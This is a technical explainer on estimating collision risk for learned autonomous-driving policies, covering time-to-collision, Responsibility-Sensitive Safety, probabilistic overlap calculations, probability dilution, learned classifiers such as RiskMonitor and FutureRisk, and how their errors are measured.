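# Risk state estimation for learned driving policies: predicting whether a proposed action leads to danger

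## What a risk state estimator predicts and how a driving system uses it

A risk state estimator takes a vehicle's current observations and the action or trajectory its driving policy proposes, and returns a score or probability that a later state will be dangerous. The driving policy, now often a neural network, turns observations into steering, braking and acceleration, or into a short planned path. Researchers call the vehicle under control the ego vehicle and the component that proposes its path the planner. An end-to-end planner learns to propose a path directly from sensor data. Such planners train on few dangerous situations and still produce some plans that run into other road users, so researchers are interested in estimating danger separately.

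In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Using Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Mo, Pei and Wu (2022) call one of their system's two modules "risk state estimation". The driver is a reinforcement learning agent, a program that tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn higher rewards. Such agents do many unsafe things while they learn. When the agent outputs an action, the risk state estimation module uses that action and the current state information to compute whether the future state will be risky. If so, the other module searches for a safer policy using Monte Carlo tree search. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) explains that this algorithm builds a tree of possible futures by sampling and simulates forward to estimate how good each state and action is.

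Mo and colleagues claim that the search makes exploration safer "by adding an additional reward for risk actions" (presumably a negative one), so the stated benefit comes during training rather than from overriding the policy when it errs. They report faster convergence and safer behaviour than with ordinary reinforcement learning in several random overtaking scenarios.

### The definition, and one traffic scene

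Written out, the quantity to estimate is

$$R_H(o,a,\pi)=P(\text{danger at some time up to } t+H \mid o_t=o,\; a_t=a,\; \pi \text{ afterwards}).$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $a$ the proposed action, $\pi$ the policy the vehicle follows after the action ends, and $H$ the horizon, in seconds or steps. The look-ahead states are the states the vehicle would reach within the horizon. $R_H$ is the probability that at least one of them is dangerous.

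For example, an ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and a van 40 m ahead has stopped, waiting to turn across the oncoming lane. Heavy oncoming traffic will keep the van there for several seconds. The planner proposes to hold speed for one second, after which the policy brakes at 6 m/s². The vehicle covers 15 m in the first second and 18.75 m while braking, so it stops 6.25 m short of the van. Each variation on this example changes one condition. For the variation with an empty oncoming lane, we assume that nine vans in ten clear the road in time.

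| Oncoming lane | Action in the first second | Policy afterwards | P(collision within 3 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| busy | hold speed | brake at 6 m/s² | 0 |
| busy | hold speed | hold speed | 1 |
| busy | accelerate at 3 m/s² | brake at 6 m/s² | 1 |
| empty | hold speed | hold speed | 0.1 |

The horizon matters just as much, because an estimator with a short horizon can rate an action as safe when it has already made a collision unavoidable. If $H$ is two seconds, every entry in the last column becomes zero, since the earliest impact comes after about 2.7 seconds. But a vehicle that has held its speed for those two seconds is 10 m from the van and needs 18.75 m to stop.

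Some estimators leave the proposed action out. Wulfe, Hartong-Redden and colleagues (2018), in *Real-time Prediction of Intermediate-Horizon Automotive Collision Risk*, estimate the risk of a scene for a vehicle that follows a given policy. They pay a reward of 1 in a collision state and 0 everywhere else, and let a collision end the episode. At most one reward can then occur, so the expected sum of rewards equals the probability of a collision. This is state-only risk, and it averages the action-conditioned risk over whatever the policy might do:

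$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

(A network that learns $Q^\pi$ is a safety critic.) Suppose the policy accelerates towards the standing van in one scene out of five, holds speed in the others, and always brakes after the first second. The state-only risk is then 0.2. This correctly forecasts how often such scenes end badly, but it can't help choose between the two actions, because it doesn't show that accelerating has a risk of 1 and holding speed a risk of 0. Wulfe and colleagues have other uses in mind, such as handing control back to a human driver or rerouting a vehicle 10 to 20 seconds ahead of trouble.

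In a synthetic dataset of 70,000 vehicle trajectories, each simulated 100 times, features of driver behaviour such as aggressiveness became more informative about rear-end collisions as the prediction horizon lengthened. An estimator may not need a precise account of what drivers do next if its horizon is one second, but it does if its horizon is ten seconds.

Methods differ in what they assume the vehicle does after the proposed action. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017), which works with a quadrotor and a radio-controlled car, conditions on a sequence of controls that fills the whole prediction horizon, so it needs no assumption about later actions. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does much the same for cars. Its estimator, RiskMonitor,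 outputs the probability that a planner's three-second plan leads to a collision at any point, but a real vehicle replans long before three seconds are up and so will rarely follow the whole plan exactly. In *CoSel* (2026), a candidate trajectory lasts two seconds, and the collision check then assumes that the vehicle continues straight at its last speed. This overstates the risk of any candidate for which a little braking afterwards would prevent a collision. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2020) starts from the dependence of risk on the driving policy, and argues that a safeguard should adapt its activation conditions to the policy it protects, partly to avoid needless interventions.

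### What counts as danger

Collisions are rare: Wulfe and colleagues put them at about two per million vehicle miles in the United States. Many studies therefore predict near misses or other surrogates, such as hard braking or a low time to collision. Surrogates provide far more examples, but using them assumes that they correlate well with collisions and cover most of the ways collisions happen.

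A reported "collision" may be only a near miss. Xiong and colleagues label a plan as colliding when another road user comes within 1.0 m of the ego vehicle. On nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives, this label applies to 8.09% of the plans from UniAD, an end-to-end planner. By UniAD's own measure, which requires the boxes around the vehicles to overlap, the collision rate at three seconds is 0.61%. The 1.0 m margin does not account for the whole gap, because Xiong and colleagues also label each plan before UniAD's final step of collision optimisation and leave out frames in which UniAD tracks no vehicle. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) uses the same recordings and planner but counts a collision only when footprints overlap at a planned waypoint, so its "collision prediction" results and those of Xiong and colleagues concern different events.

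The choice of measure may even change which planner looks safer. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) ranks four planners by a continuous risk score and by collision rate. The two rankings match for the top two planners but reverse the other two, UniAD and VAD. With 13 to 15 clips per planner, the reversal could well be chance, but a score that is sensitive to close calls can rank planners differently from one that counts only collisions.

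Severity is a further matter. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, define risk as expected severity,

$$R=\int_{\mathcal{B}} s(z)\,p(z)\,dz,$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of configurations in which the vehicles collide, $p$ their probability density and $s$ the severity, which depends on both speeds, the relative heading and the parts of the vehicles that meet. If $s$ is constant, only the collision probability remains. In the scene with the van, the vehicle that accelerates and then brakes hits the van at about 6.5 m/s, and the vehicle that never brakes hits it at 15 m/s. Both have a collision probability of 1, but the second impact carries more than five times the kinetic energy. Kahn and colleagues build this difference into their cost, which multiplies the collision probability by the square of the speed. RiskMonitor leaves severity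 out, and for a sound reason: the training signal it learns from adds up overlaps between vehicles and takes no account of speed, so Xiong and colleagues predict only whether that signal is positive.

### Three uses of the estimate

The simplest way to use a risk estimate is to veto dangerous actions. If the estimated risk reaches a threshold, the vehicle discards the proposed action and carries out a fallback, such as braking to a stop. In simulation, Xiong and colleagues connect RiskMonitor to the UniAD planner this way. Once the risk reaches the threshold at any planning step, a controller brakes the car at up to 6 m/s² and keeps the brake on until the run ends. RiskMonitor raises an alarm about an already trained planner without changing the planner's weights.

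A veto helps only if the fallback is less dangerous than the action it replaces, so knowing the risk of the action alone is not enough. The veto threshold must also allow some risk. *CoSel* notes that the predicted paths of other road users cover much of the road near an intersection, so a rule that requires avoiding all of them rejects most candidates in which the vehicle moves. *CoSel* therefore allows a "risk budget" at each decision. A yes-or-no alarm also omits when a collision might happen. *Collision Probability Distribution Estimation via Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) argues for keeping the distribution of collision probability over time, because a high probability of collision in the near future calls for quicker action than the same probability later.

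Ranking requires no threshold, because the planner generates several candidates and the system picks the best. Kahn and colleagues choose the control sequence with the lowest sum of task cost and expected collision cost, execute its first action, and repeat the calculation. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search to find a set of safe candidates and a learned trajectory scorer to select the most human-like among them. If risk is the only criterion, the estimates only have to put the candidates in the right order, so doubling every probability would not change the choice. The scale of the estimates matters when risk is added to other terms such as progress or comfort, as in Kahn and colleagues' method. Ranking also selects a candidate even when all of them are bad.

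The estimate can also serve as a penalty during training. Mo and colleagues' system uses it this way, as does an earlier "fear" model by Lipton and colleagues, which predicts risky events to shape the learning process, according to *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (2019). End-to-end planners commonly train with a related term, a collision loss that grows when a plan comes too close to other road users. Errors in a penalty are harder to trace than errors in a veto, because the policy learns without a penalty for any danger the estimator misses, and there is no separate alarm to inspect once the car is on the road.

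Some designs fall outside these three. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) feeds a collision-risk score into the driving network as an additional input, and training determines how the network uses it.

### Measuring the errors

Suppose an estimator scores 1,000 proposed actions, of which 80 are dangerous, and raises an alarm above some threshold.

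| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (80) | 60 hits | 20 missed dangers |
| Safe (920) | 92 false alarms | 828 correct passes |

The recall is 60 out of 80, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is 92 out of 920, or 10%. The precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 60 out of 152, or 39%. A lower threshold catches some of the missed dangers but raises more false alarms. To set the threshold for braking, Xiong and colleagues maximise Youden's J, which is recall minus false-alarm rate (0.65 in the table). This treats a one-point drop in recall as equal to a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate, regardless of how rare or severe the danger is.

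Two common measures summarise performance across all thresholds. AUROC is the chance that a random dangerous case scores above a random safe one, so random guessing scores 50%. Average precision is the precision averaged over recall levels. Only average precision depends on the base rate, the share of cases that are dangerous. If danger were about ten times rarer, with 80 dangerous actions among 10,000, the same estimator would raise 992 false alarms and its precision would fall below 6%, while its AUROC would not change. Results for the stronger version of RiskMonitor show the effect of the base rate. On nuScenes, where 8.09% of UniAD's plans count as dangerous, it reaches an AUROC of 90.3% and an average precision of 61.8%. On simulated emergencies, where 50.4% do, its AUROC is slightly lower at 87.2%, but its average precision rises to 88.5% because danger is more common.

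Counting single frames is misleading too, because one hazard sets off several alarms in a row, so Xiong and colleagues also count events. They treat a run of consecutive alarms as one event, and call it false if no dangerous frame occurs during the run or in the next three seconds. The number of false events per minute is closer to what a passenger would notice.

AUROC and average precision don't measure whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. Halving every output of an estimator leaves both metrics unchanged, but a veto with a fixed threshold would then allow some actions it used to stop. In a calibrated estimator, the predicted risks match the observed frequencies, so about 35% of actions with an estimated risk of 0.35 end in danger. *CoSel* reports that, for constant-speed test trajectories on maps new to its predictor, a predicted risk of 0.35 corresponded to an observed collision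 frequency of 0.24. The predictor overestimated risk in this case, but it may underestimate it in others. Xiong and colleagues mention calibrating RiskMonitor's outputs as a possible extension, so an output of 0.3 can't be assumed to mean a 30% chance of danger, despite the model's good AUROC.

The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones. It is the mean of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $y$ is 1 if danger followed and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. For a group with a true frequency of 0.24, predicting 0.35 gives 0.1945 and predicting 0.24 gives 0.1824. The difference is the square of the calibration error, $0.11^2$. When danger is rare, the score should be compared with a baseline, because an estimator that always outputs zero detects no danger but still scores 0.08 on the 1,000 actions above and 0.008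 on the 10,000.

### Open loop, closed loop and changed conditions

An open-loop test gives the planner recorded sensor data and compares the plan it proposes with where the other road users actually went. The recorded car never follows the plan, and nobody in the recording reacts to it, so labeling the plan "dangerous" assumes that the others would have moved the same way regardless. The advantage is that the traffic is real, but there may be too little of it. The nuScenes validation drives total 50 minutes, which Xiong and colleagues point out is too short to measure a rate of one false alarm per hour.

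In a closed-loop test, the plan determines how the vehicle moves. NeuroNCAP, the simulator that Xiong and colleagues use, passes each plan to a controller and a model of the vehicle's motion, then renders what the vehicle's cameras would capture from its new position. Only this kind of test can show whether braking after an alarm prevents the crash. But NeuroNCAP contains only safety-critical scenarios, so it cannot be used to measure how often the same monitor would trigger unnecessary braking in ordinary driving.

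Either test can overstate how well an estimator will perform if the conditions of use differ from those of training. This difference, called distribution shift, may lie in the place, the weather, the sensors or the behaviour of other drivers. Using the estimator can also cause it, because a vehicle that starts to brake on alarms soon reaches states that its earlier policy never visited. Kahn and colleagues warn that a classifier trained to recognise danger gives no meaningful output for a completely novel input and may well rate an unsafe scene safe. They train several networks on resampled data and raise the estimated risk when the outputs disagree more, so that the robot slows down in unfamiliar surroundings. This works only to the extent that the networks disagree in those surroundings.

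## Computing risk from geometry and predicted motion

Some risk estimates need no training data, only an assumption about how road users will move. The simplest assumption is that they all keep their present velocity. Time-to-collision (TTC), which *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) traces to Hayward's work in 1972, is the time left until two of them would then overlap. When one car follows another in a lane,

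$$\text{TTC}=\frac{d}{v_r-v_f},$$

where $d$ is the gap, $v_r$ the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ the speed of the car in front. If the rear car is no faster than the front car, the gap never closes and the TTC is infinite.

An ego vehicle travelling at 15 m/s, 30 m behind a stationary car, has a time to collision (TTC) of 2 s. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 18.75 m, so the vehicle stops in time if it starts to brake after half a second (7.5 m + 18.75 m = 26.25 m). If it waits a full second, it needs 33.75 m and hits the car at about 6.7 m/s. The initial TTC is 2 s in both cases because it does not depend on when or how hard the vehicle brakes.

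A TTC of 2 s also means different things at different speeds. At 30 m/s and a distance of 60 m the TTC is again 2 s, but braking alone takes 75 m. At 5 m/s and 10 m, the vehicle could wait a second and a half and still stop. With a stationary obstacle, a vehicle at speed $v$ that brakes at $b$ after a delay $\rho$ stops in time only if

$$\text{TTC}>\rho+\frac{v}{2b},$$

so a fixed alarm threshold will be too lenient at high speed or too strict at low speed.

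To judge a proposed action, an estimator can compute the TTC in the look-ahead state. Holding speed for one second leaves a 15 m gap and a TTC of 1 s. Even with no delay, braking at 6 m/s² from that state would require a TTC of at least 1.25 s to avoid a collision, so braking after this action would be too late.

TTC in this form considers only motion along the line of approach, but a driver can also steer. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) instead proposes measuring the smallest constant relative acceleration, in any direction, that would avoid a collision. In the example, stopping within 30 m takes 3.75 m/s² of braking. If moving 2 m sideways would clear the stationary car, 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration for two seconds is enough, and the encounter looks much less severe, though this is realistic only if there is room beside the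 car.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Two cars travelling at the same speed 3 m apart have an infinite TTC, yet the rear car will hit the front car if the front car brakes hard. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) cover this case in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules they developed at Mobileye. They concede that no vehicle on a busy road can be absolutely safe, since a car with traffic on every side can do nothing if a neighbour steers into it. RSS therefore aims only to ensure that the vehicle never causes an accident as long as other road users behave within stated limits.

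For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+ .$$

Here $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, $a_{\text{acc}}$ the most it might accelerate during that time, $b_{\min}$ the least it will brake afterwards, and $b_{\max}$ the hardest the front car might brake. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

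With $\rho=0.5$ s, $a_{\text{acc}}=3$ m/s² and $b_{\min}=6$ m/s², the safe gap for a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s behind a stationary car is 30.6 m, so RSS classes the 30 m gap in the example as dangerous. The vehicle would stop in 26.25 m if it held its speed for half a second and then braked at 6 m/s², but RSS also allows for it to be accelerating when the danger arises. If the front car is also travelling at 15 m/s and may brake at up to 8 m/s², the safe gap is 16.5 m.

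When the gap becomes unsafe, RSS prescribes a "proper response." During the response time, the rear car may accelerate at no more than $a_{\text{acc}}$. It must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or more until the gap is safe again, and if it stops, it must stay stopped until then. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always responds this way never hits the car in front. Each unsafe period starts from a safe gap, and the response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again. With several cars around, the vehicle computes an acceleration limit for each and obeys the strictest. RSS thus provides both a test for danger and a fallback action, and the proof covers the two together.

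The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than $b_{\max}$. Setting $b_{\max}$ very high makes this unlikely but makes the vehicle extremely defensive. With $b_{\max}$ infinite, the safe gap behind a car moving at 15 m/s grows from 16.5 m to 30.6 m, the same as behind a parked car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these parameters, because setting them means deciding what a driver may reasonably expect of others.

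Two cars approaching head-on must both brake, and the car on the wrong side is expected to brake harder. If both travel at 15 m/s and the wrong-way car brakes at 6 m/s² and the other at 4 m/s², the safe gap is about 72 m. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later proved the same-direction and head-on rules for cars whose motion follows differential equations. The proof assumes that a car must stop and change gear before it reverses.

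RSS gives only a binary risk estimate. It classifies a state as "dangerous" if a collision could follow when others do the worst that the rules allow, however unlikely that is. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) points out a drawback of vetoing every such state, which is that the proper response can make the ride uncomfortable and waste fuel. The formula also assumes that distances and speeds are known, but a real vehicle estimates them from noisy sensors.

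### Collision probability from uncertain predictions

If a predictor supplies a distribution over where another road user will be, the estimator can compute how likely an overlap is. At a single instant $k$ this probability is

$$p_k=\int_{\mathcal A} f_k(y)\,dy,$$

where $y$ is the other vehicle's position and heading relative to the ego vehicle, $f_k$ its predicted density and $\mathcal A$ the set of values at which the two vehicles overlap. In one dimension, with a Gaussian prediction of mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and an overlap between $a$ and $b$, the integral is $\Phi\left(\frac{b-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For rectangular cars that can point in any direction there is generally no such closed form.

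Tolksdorf and colleagues, who define risk as expected severity, get around this by covering each car with a few overlapping circles. The circles take up slightly more space than the car, so the method can only overstate the collision probability. For each relative position, it finds the headings at which circles from the two cars meet. With Gaussian uncertainty and a simple severity formula, the integrals over heading and speed have closed forms, leaving only a two-dimensional integral over position to compute numerically. On a laptop, one estimate took 0.26 ms with two circles per car and 0.43 ms with three. Including severity added less than 0.01 ms to the time needed for collision probability alone.

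The speed of the calculation is better supported than the severity values. Tolksdorf and colleagues test the method on five simulated encounters in which the cars move at constant velocity and pass through each other. At first contact, the risk is 2.0 × 10⁵ in the head-on case and 1.5 × 10⁵ in the rear-end case, but these numbers depend on weights that the researchers chose for each pair of colliding parts. The speed term is also doubtful. For an ego vehicle at 15 m/s and another car at 5 m/s, the term is 250 in a head-on collision (the sum of the squared speeds) and 200 in a rear-end collision (their difference). But the energy that deforms two cars that lock together depends on the square of the closing speed, which is 400 head-on and 100 from behind. A planner using the published formula would therefore underestimate how much worse the head-on crash is. The method also treats errors in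 position, heading and speed as independent, although a car that turns more sharply than predicted will be off in both position and heading.

An estimate of this kind applies to one instant, but a planner usually needs the probability of any collision over the horizon. The probabilities at single instants only bound it:

$$\max_k p_k\;\le\;P(\text{any collision})\;\le\;\min\left(1,\sum_k p_k\right).$$

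If the overlap probability is 2% at each of 30 instants in a three-second plan, the probability over the whole plan is between 2% and 60%. Treating the instants as independent gives $1-0.98^{30}=45\%$, but checking twice as often would raise this to 70% even though the traffic is the same. The instants are correlated, because a car that is half a metre closer than the sensors indicate is likely to still be closer than indicated at the next instant.

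Monte Carlo sampling handles this dependence if each sample is a complete future, because errors that persist over time then persist within the sample. The estimator draws a path for every road user, checks the proposed trajectory against all of them, and counts the share of futures with a collision at any point. Rare collisions are hard to estimate this way. With 1,000 samples and a true probability of 1%, the estimate has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. If the true probability is one in 10,000, about nine in ten runs of that size contain no collisions and give an estimate of zero.

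*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) describes a sampling method that needs less computation, tested on a small wheeled robot among simulated pedestrians. The planner generates many candidate control sequences and estimates the risk of each. At every time step, it draws one set of points in the area that the candidates cover and reuses the set for all of them. It weights each point by the probability that the robot's body covers it, which has a closed form, and by the probability that a pedestrian is there. The planner adds the result to the candidate's cost and rejects the candidate if the risk exceeds a limit. This limit applies to each time step separately, so a 2% limit over 30 steps could in principle permit a total risk of up to 60%.

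With several road users, the usual formula for the probability of colliding with at least one is

$$P=1-\prod_j(1-p_j).$$

The formula assumes that the collisions are independent events. Serfling and colleagues explicitly assume that each pedestrian's position is independent of the others' given the predictor's output. For five cars with a 10% collision probability each, the formula gives 41%. But if all five are waiting at the same red light and will cross the ego vehicle's path only if the light changes early, then either all five are a danger or none is, and the correct answer is 10%. An error in the ego vehicle's estimate of its own position has a similar effect, because it shifts the distance to every other road user at once. An estimator can restore independence by applying the formula separately to each state of the light, or each possible ego position, and averaging the results.

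### When the predicted variance is wrong

A good integration method does not help if the standard deviation it uses is wrong. The table gives overlap probabilities based only on the sideways distance between two vehicles when they draw level, assuming that they overlap if their centres are within 1 m of each other. The other vehicle's predicted position is either dead ahead or 2 m to the side, which leaves a gap of 1 m.

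| Standard deviation | 0.5 m | 1 m | 2 m | 5 m | 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted dead ahead | 95% | 68% | 38% | 16% | 8% |
| Predicted gap of 1 m | 2.3% | 16% | 24% | 15% | 8% |

If the true standard deviation is 1 m and the estimator uses 0.5 m, it computes a collision probability of 2.3% for a near miss when the real probability is 16%. Overstating the standard deviation raises the computed risk of the near miss at first, but every increase lowers the computed risk for the vehicle dead ahead. With a standard deviation of 5 m, no predicted position gives a probability above 16%, so a veto with a threshold of 20% will never trigger, even with a vehicle standing in the ego vehicle's path. At 10 m, the computed risk is almost the same for a vehicle dead ahead as for one that the ego vehicle will clear by a metre.

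This effect is called probability dilution and is best known from spaceflight. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) show in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* that it arises because the colliding positions occupy a fixed, bounded region, and the share of the distribution inside that region eventually shrinks as the distribution widens. If the uncertainty about the distance between two satellites is ten times their combined size, the calculated probability of a miss is at least 99.5%, even when they are on a collision course. The percentage is higher than in the table because uncertainty in two dimensions dilutes the probability faster.

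Lowering the alarm threshold catches more collisions, but still misses them when the uncertainty is large enough. A NASA group treats computed collision probabilities above 4.4 in 10,000 as high risk. According to Balch and colleagues, this threshold would catch 91% of impending head-on collisions when the uncertainty is ten times the combined size of the two objects, 65% when it is twenty times, and none when it is more than about 34 times.

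Whether a diluted probability is wrong depends on the source of the spread. If a driver might swerve anywhere across a wide area, a collision at one particular spot is less likely. If the spread comes from a poor sensor, the other vehicle is in one definite place, and worse data don't make it safer to drive there. Traffic predictions include both errors in measured positions and uncertainty about what people will do. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) notes that the standard satellite calculation in effect assumes beforehand that all positions are equally likely. That is a poor assumption on a road, because vehicles mostly keep to lanes. An estimator that uses this knowledge starts with less spread.

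Balch and colleagues recommend acting whenever the uncertainty regions around the two objects overlap, which caps the risk of a missed collision at a chosen level. This is workable for a satellite with fuel to spare, but a car with a standard deviation of 5 m would have to brake for anything within about 10 m of its path, including most oncoming traffic. Serfling and colleagues test their planner with deliberately miscalibrated uncertainties and describe both failures in robots. Too much uncertainty can make a robot freeze, and extreme uncertainty can dilute the calculated risk until the robot drives into danger. The practical remedy is to estimate the variance accurately, but the formulas above take it as given.

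### Measures that learn from context

TTC and RSS mark some encounters as near misses but give no crash probability. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, can estimate one by fitting a curve to the most extreme values observed, such as the shortest TTCs, and extending it to the point of collision. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a study by Anis and colleagues that used TTCs from automated vehicles' sensors to estimate crash risk on roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The extrapolation works only if crashes are more extreme versions of the same events as near misses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that this holds for the difficult, rare cases.

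The Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure (GSSM) combines this theory with machine learning. *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on everyday driving to predict how much space road users normally keep in a given situation. GSSM then rates the current spacing by how extreme it is for that situation, so a gap that is ordinary in slow traffic can be rated as extreme on a wet motorway. The training samples come from three collections of recorded traffic, highD, ArgoverseHV and SHRP2 (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025, *Data underlying the publication*). Jiao and colleagues report that GSSM warned earlier and more accurately than existing measures in rear-end, merging and crossing encounters. The direction of the spacing, the road surface and the motion over the past second contributed most to rising risk.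 GSSM's output is an intensity with no upper limit, so a system that needs a probability would have to calibrate it against real outcomes.

FutureRisk, the continuous score that *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* uses to rank planners, keeps a physical formula at its centre and lets a neural network adjust it within limits. The formula gives the time margin that an encounter requires:

$$\tau=t_{\text{react}}+\frac{v_{\text{close}}}{a_{\text{avail}}}+\epsilon,$$

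which is the reaction time, plus the closing speed divided by the available deceleration, plus an allowance for uncertainty. For the vehicle approaching a stationary car at 15 m/s, with half a second to react, 6 m/s² of braking and no allowance, $\tau$ is 3 s. This is stricter than the 1.75 s that the vehicle needs to stop, but the network may shift the median margin to anywhere between half and twice the formula's value. A further output estimates when a critical event will occur, meaning a collision or an unusually hard evasive manoeuvre. The risk for one road user is roughly the probability that such an event comes sooner than the required margin. A final correction can move this risk by a limited amount, at most from 50% to 88% or 12%, and $1-\prod_j(1-R_j)$ combines the road users. Since the total grows with the number of road users, the score can compare trajectories only within the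 same traffic.

FutureRisk computes its score from what actually happened over a four-second window. Its developers call it "a retrospective score, not an online predictor", so it cannot be used to veto an action before the vehicle takes it. They tested it on DeepAccident, a set of simulated traffic scenes with recorded collisions.

| Measure | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| FutureRisk | 79.3% | 49.0% |
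| TTC with two-dimensional projection | 68.5% | 42.5% |
| GSSM | 56.7% | 22.6% |
| RSS | 52.9% | 19.9% |

About 20% of the cases in DeepAccident are collisions, so random scores would have an average precision of about 20%, and RSS did no better. RSS flags every gap that is too short for the worst case, and most such gaps end without contact, so its low score partly reflects what it is designed to flag. Among trajectories without a collision, RSS tracked the severity of evasive manoeuvres better than FutureRisk did (rank correlations of 0.36 and 0.28). GSSM was also at a disadvantage, because it was trained on real traffic and not retrained for the simulated scenes, while FutureRisk was trained on other scenes from the same dataset. Learned estimators are often compared with rules, and RiskMonitor also has a rule-based check among its baselines, but what such a comparison shows depends heavily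 on whether the rule was meant to predict collisions.

FutureRisk also reached an AUROC of 82.7% on a second simulated dataset, Bench2Drive, without retraining. Bench2Drive has no collision labels, so the developers generated them with a geometric overlap test. The same test helped produce FutureRisk's training targets, so this result is weaker evidence than the DeepAccident result.

In another trial, the developers took one collision and shifted the ego vehicle's path sideways in small steps, by up to 6 m. A score based on time to collision (TTC) dropped from its maximum to zero within 2 cm, whereas FutureRisk changed smoothly. But FutureRisk varied by no more than 0.19 over the whole range, so a path with ample clearance scored nearly as high as the collision.

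In the planner comparison, which uses 13 to 15 clips per planner, UniAD has a mean risk of 0.382 and VAD 0.423. The developers attribute almost all of this difference to one clip. In it, UniAD's path leads to a collision after 0.6 s and scores 0.962, while VAD's path comes within 3.4 m of another road user without a collision during the four seconds and scores 0.975. Removing the clip for VAD alone lowers its mean to 0.383, close to UniAD's mean with the clip included. Removing it for both planners also lowers UniAD's mean, to about 0.341, which leaves the gap almost unchanged.

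## Classifiers trained on recorded and simulated outcomes

A classifier can learn to recognise danger from examples instead of formulas, but recorded driving contains almost no crashes. At the US average of about two collisions per million vehicle miles, fifty minutes of driving at 30 mph, or 25 miles, would include 0.00005 collisions on average. Researchers have therefore taken dangerous examples from simulators, from recordings where a planner's proposal would have hit something, and from dashcam footage of real accidents. "Dangerous" means something different in each case, so the classifiers predict different things.

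### Simulating the missing crashes

In 2018, Wulfe and colleagues proposed a three-step method for predicting highway collisions 10 to 20 seconds ahead without any recorded crashes to train on.

The first step generates dangerous scenes. A Bayesian network, a set of linked conditional probabilities, draws each vehicle's gap, speed, size and driver traits given the speed of the vehicle in front. Scenes from this network, $P$, rarely lead to a collision because they represent ordinary traffic. Importance sampling instead draws from an altered network, $Q$, in which dangerous scenes are common, and gives each scene the weight $w=P/Q$. A configuration that $Q$ produces 50 times as often as $P$ then counts one fiftieth as much in training. Only one vehicle per scene comes from $Q$, because a road full of dangerous drivers would be so improbable under $P$ that its weight would be close to zero.

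They found $Q$ with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples scenes and shifts the distribution towards those that best meet a goal, in this case a collision 10 to 20 seconds later. The resulting scenes look harmless at first, with an ego driver who is attentive, less aggressive than usual and slower than the vehicle ahead. This prevents a crash in the first 10 seconds, which would not count. The driver then speeds up, becomes distracted and hits the vehicle in front.

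The second step simulates each scene many times and labels it with the share of runs that end in a collision. With 100 runs, the label for a scene with a true risk of 1% has a standard error of one percentage point, so individual labels are imprecise. The simulated drivers follow a standard car-following model with a 0.2 s reaction delay and lapses in attention. In each tenth of a second, an attentive driver has a 5% chance of becoming distracted and a distracted driver has a 30% chance of recovering, so drivers are distracted about a seventh of the time. How realistic the labels are depends on how well this driver model reproduces the causes of real crashes.

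A neural network $V$ then learns to predict the labels $y_i$ from scene features $x_i$ by minimising

$$-\sum_i w_i\left[y_i\log V(x_i)+(1-y_i)\log(1-V(x_i))\right].$$

Real recordings fit the same formula, except that each real scene happens only once, so its label is 0 or 1.

The third step, domain adaptation, deals with the differences between simulated and real traffic. A second network learns to classify scenes as real or simulated from the risk network's internal features. Training penalises the risk network when the second network classifies correctly, which pushes the risk network towards features that are similar in both kinds of data.

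Wulfe and colleagues tested the full method only on artificial data, using a separate simulation of 70 vehicles on a circular track as a stand-in for the real world. Adding simulated crashes improved the predictions for scenes with some risk. Domain adaptation worked best when the stand-in data contained few collisions, but pooling the two datasets gave better results overall when it contained more.

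Wulfe and colleagues ran a narrower test on real traffic using NGSIM, a public set of vehicle trajectories that includes 45 minutes on a five-lane stretch of US Highway 101. These trajectories contain no collisions, so the researchers predicted whether a vehicle's time to collision would fall below 3 seconds. This happened in about 5% of samples, often enough that they skipped importance sampling and added 50,000 ordinary simulated samples instead. The simulated data raised average precision when the real training set had few positive examples. When the real set had more, a network trained on real data alone did best.

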